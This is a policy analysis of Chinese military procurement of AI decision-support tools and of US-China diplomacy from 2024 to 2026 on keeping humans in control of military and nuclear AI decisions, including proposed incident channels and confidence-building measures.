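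An adversary could also cause the error on purpose, and Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul give the examples of flooding social media with false signals and disrupting companies that sell satellite images. The attacker may only want to confuse the other side's software, but could set off a real military response. Deliberate signals also become harder to send, because a model that counts hostile words may misinterpret a warning written for diplomats. Probasco and colleagues therefore want the United States to rethink how it signals to China if Beijing comes to rely on these systems.

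Human analysts misread the news too, and Chinese commanders would presumably have secret intelligence to check the software against. But some of their information about their own forces may be no better. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear in purges will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that these reports will feed the systems meant to correct human judgement. New military regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units do this. Lim expects less trouble for targeting and undersea tracking, which depend mainly on sensors.

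### Warnings and purchases

Chinese military writers warned in journals from 2020 to 2022 about unreliable software and rushed decisions. In 2023 and 2024, the PLA asked companies for decision software on short deadlines. The RFPs are limited evidence of a contradiction. The set includes no classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons in it. They did not count requests by type, because many were vague or covered several tasks. They do not know which projects produced anything that worked, or whether the PLA adopted the results. The notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so readers cannot easily check the interpretation.

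Probasco and colleagues report no requests for explainability in the RFPs. Testing comes up only in passing, for example in requests for three benchmark datasets for detecting deepfakes and for tools to stress-test encryption. Some notices include reliability standards, such as one for cameras that make an erroneous capture less than once in 10 million times. The study describes no comparable standard for decision support, though the quality of military advice is much harder to specify than a camera's error rate.

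This absence is weak evidence because the researchers were cataloguing uses of AI and quote only a small share of the notices. They also largely set aside requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and training, where demands for testing and human control might be more common. The PLA could also put such demands in contracts or internal rules.

The bleakest explanation for the gap is that the PLA heard the warnings and ignored them. The short deadlines are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with caution, because a small prototype is a cheap way to find out that a system doesn't work. The harm comes only if the PLA fields the system without finding that out.

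It is more plausible that the PLA treats the technical complaints as a list of problems to fix. The RFPs match many of them. The PLA requested software to see through camouflage and clutter, systems to collect and fuse data, ways to move information between networks, and tools to detect hidden backdoors. Any modern military might want these things, so the match does not prove that anyone in procurement read the articles.

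The warnings about escalation have no such match in the procurement files. No company can slow an arms race in six months, and faster decisions are part of what the PLA is paying for. The most likely explanation here is that different people write the warnings and buy the software. A scholar of strategic stability and a unit shopping for target-recognition software have different jobs and may never read each other's work. RAND's review supports this, since it found little about escalation in PLA publications that were mostly technical. But some of the strongest warnings came from the PLA's own National University of Defense Technology. CSET is well placed to test this explanation by comparing the units that issued the RFPs with the writers' affiliations.

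## May 2024 to November 2026: shared worries and US-China talks

Bresnick thought American diplomats could use the Chinese journal articles. After the first official talks on AI, press coverage suggested that the American side doubted whether China took the risks seriously. He told McBrien and colleagues that he found this believable, since Beijing may not want to restrict itself. But the articles show that some people inside the Chinese system share the American worries, and he hoped the National Security Council officials who run the talks would use the articles as "jumping off points".

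A Chinese diplomat might dismiss American concern about unexplained errors in nuclear early warning as an American preoccupation, or as a pretext for slowing China down. An American diplomat can answer that Chinese specialists have described the same danger in their own journals. The Chinese diplomat need not agree, but will find the subject harder to dismiss. However, if criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China, being quoted by name and praised by an American negotiator could make matters worse for an author, and editors may become more careful about what they print.

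Bresnick wanted American officials to use the talks to find out whether Chinese officials share the scholars' views, and to stress that uncontrollable escalation is not in Beijing's interest either.

### Bresnick's proposals

In June 2024, Bresnick proposed talks on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control, setting standards for testing and evaluating military AI, and adopting confidence-building measures. These measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding, such as notifying the other side of incidents. He hoped the talks would improve mutual understanding and perhaps prevent an arms race.

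In September 2024 he added a proposal for norms on using AI during crises. One such norm might bar both sides from letting armed drones fire without an operator's approval during a crisis. He also wanted future rounds of the official dialogue to focus on military technology.

Probasco and colleagues made the next proposal in their February 2026 study of PLA procurement. They recommended talks on the responsible use of AI decision support systems. The talks might eventually lead to "technical minimum standards" and norms. A minimum standard could, for example, require the software to show a commander where each piece of information came from.

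In March 2026, Bresnick and the same co-authors described diplomatic exchanges and Track II discussions as "crucial channels" for shaping norms. Track II discussions are unofficial meetings between experts, who often have close ties to their governments. Bresnick had already recommended such meetings in 2024. However, *China's AI Arsenal* mainly urges Washington to experiment with military AI and adopt it faster, and includes only one sentence about talking to China, near the end. A Chinese official who read it might reasonably take the call for faster adoption more seriously than the support for talks.

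In both 2024 and 2026, Bresnick thought the talks were unlikely to produce binding agreements. He told McBrien and colleagues that the governments would struggle even to exchange information about their AI capabilities. When McBrien asked whether the hopeful ending of the 2024 study was sincere, Bresnick replied that he was not so much hopeful as convinced that "we need to try".

### What the governments had said by 2024

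In December 2021, before Bresnick began his study, China published a position paper on regulating military AI that acknowledged some of these risks. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the paper's list of dangers, which includes "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts". American officials could therefore see that Beijing recognized the problem without consulting obscure journals.

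The journals help show whether Beijing was sincere when it told foreign diplomats that arms races are bad. A government loses little by saying this to diplomats, but the journal authors were writing for other Chinese specialists. A worry that appears in both places is more likely to be sincere. However, some authors may only have been repeating the official line, particularly those who published in 2022.

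The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to it the previous November. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial meeting in Thailand at about the same time, which went into more depth. Bresnick thought that Geneva exposed tensions but was a step in the right direction. A later commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), has a harsher subtitle, "Previous dialogues ended in failure."

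The two governments produced one clear statement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Bresnick had proposed limits on AI in nuclear command five months before the statement, but by CNAS's account the diplomacy began well before his study appeared. None of the accounts of the talks credits his work with any part in it.

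China has been less willing to sign international declarations. It did not endorse Washington's 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for safeguards against bias, accidents and unintended escalation. That year it joined the United States in a non-binding call to action at a summit in The Hague, but it did not support the more detailed "blueprint" that about 60 countries backed in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed.

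China may object more to who drafts a declaration on military AI than to what is in it. Qi (2026), who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the Chinese and American positions are not fundamentally at odds "in spirit". Qi also notes that Beijing wants countries to write the rules under the United Nations. China's own position paper asks for prudence and responsibility in terms that an American official could accept.

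### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They met again in Washington that September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September, in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026), that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published statements that went somewhat further.

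The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Lonergan quotes, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. American officials said the next exchange would take place by November and the two countries would form "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to the vaguer Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, the countries "can continue" their dialogue and AI must stay under human control. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

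Lonergan describes the proposed channel as a way to notify the other side of AI-related national security incidents. It is unclear what counts as one. A stray military drone might qualify, but the channel may be meant at least as much for cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side when it proposed the channel, had earlier warned that AI could help attackers strike American banks.

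The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The brief announcement did not mention AI, but the memorandum would presumably apply to a crisis caused by AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to communicate more about the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua reports this as Xi's own remark, not as an agreement between the two leaders. The account does not mention military decisions, a session of the AI dialogue or the signing of the military memorandum.

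The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase is a label for the relationship as a whole, although it sounds like nuclear arms control. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also lists it first among September's results, and there the leaders base it on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

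The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it in a CNBC interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report. According to Bessent, the presidents agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

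The differences between Bessent's versions would matter in practice. Some warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Using one in that mode would break a rule that humans take part in every military decision, but not a rule that covers only major operations. "Involved" is also a low standard, since an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is involved. Outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted unless the governments publish a text.

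### Proposals and agreements compared

Bresnick's proposal on nuclear command has come closest to being met. But the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while command and control also includes early warning and communications. If an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision. Qi similarly argues that the problem is more than "controlling the button", because AI is embedded at many points in large systems of people and machines.

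Of the confidence-building measures, the incident channel is the clearest match. Both governments have promised it in writing but have published few details. The planned military memorandum would be another. The governments could use the AI dialogue to discuss Bresnick's other subjects, but its published purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits in general.

The understanding that Bessent described comes closest to a norm for crises, but it does not appear in China's written account. In describing it, Bessent said nothing specific about crises, when commanders would be under the most pressure to let machines act faster.

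The governments have announced nothing on testing standards or on minimum standards for decision support. Agreeing on these would require much more of them than a statement of principle. A military that compares its test methods with a rival's may reveal where its systems fail, and the rival could use that knowledge in a war. Qi suggests only that the two countries might "perhaps even, in the future" share some testing and validation practices. The difficulty of cooperating on testing is awkward for Bresnick's argument, because he counts weak standards and testing among the most serious obstacles the journal writers describe. The two countries' engineers could probably have a useful conversation about testing, but their governments have good reasons to prevent it.

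Unofficial meetings, which need no agreement between governments, have continued. Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution had held 14 rounds of their dialogue on AI and security by June 2026. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", and says the experts have been able to explore issues before the governments had fully developed positions on them. Qi believes Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

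### Can talks work?

Bresnick accepts that Chinese officials may not share the scholars' fears, and he sees talks as a way to find out. Since he wrote, Xi has repeatedly endorsed human control of AI, so he at least uses the same language as the scholars. The US and Chinese presidents could still agree that humans must stay in control while worrying about different things. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the regime and the Party as well as to international security. A Chinese official who speaks of AI escaping control may be thinking partly of software that spreads forbidden political ideas.

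A more practical problem is that China shut or ignored crisis channels in 2022 and 2023. Bresnick cites senior American officials who believe that China does this to pressure the United States into changing its lawful operations. If they are right, adding another channel will not change China's incentive to stay silent.

Contacts have improved since then. The two militaries reopened lines of communication in late 2023 and held their annual defence policy talks in December 2025 (The Star, *Senior US and Chinese defence officials meet as 'military-to-military' dialogue continues*, 2025). By July 2026, Stars and Stripes (2026) was describing renewed military contacts after more than a decade of deteriorating relations. But both governments wanted to talk during this period, and the channels have failed before when one of them did not.

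Qi proposes a channel with a narrower purpose, which might survive a crisis better. The two sides would use it to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without settling who is to blame. They would agree in advance to exchange the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident they are about its source, any signs of spoofing, and what they are doing to contain it.

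If a Chinese patrol drone malfunctioned and flew at an American destroyer, Beijing would have a strong reason to call, because the Americans might otherwise assume that someone had ordered an attack. China's usual reasons for staying silent would be weaker in this case. The Americans would still have to decide whether to believe the call, since Beijing could say the same thing about a drone it had sent on purpose. Information about the fault and a record of honest reports from earlier incidents would make the call easier to believe. A channel would not help if two automated systems went from a radar lock to shooting in seconds, but it could help afterwards, when both governments were deciding whether to retaliate.

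Many people in each country fear that the other is ahead, so both have a further reason to refuse limits, which they may see as preserving the other's advantage. Bessent did little to ease that suspicion in the interview about Shenzhen, where he also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and defended restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

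Lonergan avoids this problem by asking less of the dialogue and incident channel announced in September. They would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement, so Lonergan thinks it a mistake to judge them as arms control. They are confidence-building measures, like those Washington and Moscow used during the Cold War, and can be worthwhile if they make the two sides more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. CNAS likewise argues that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation.

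This is a good response to the fear of falling behind, because a country can report an accident without giving up a weapon. It also avoids the difficulty of verifying limits on software. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but to check software they would need to examine the code, and its owner could change it after they left. But measures like these do little about the arms race, which Bresnick had hoped talks might help prevent. They also depend on both governments choosing to use them when they are needed.

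Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials argue the talks serve America's own interests, because discussing AI safety gives Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say as little as possible.

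Qi supports cooperation but doubts that shared fears can take it very far. Qi argues that neither country is likely to give up a military advantage in AI unilaterally, and that recognizing common risks is not enough to overcome the suspicion that drives each to respond to the other. Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which two countries that only want to be safe end up threatening each other, because China and the United States also hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. Even if Chinese officials agree that the danger is real, an American official who cites the journals may therefore be unable to get them to accept anything that would slow the PLA down.
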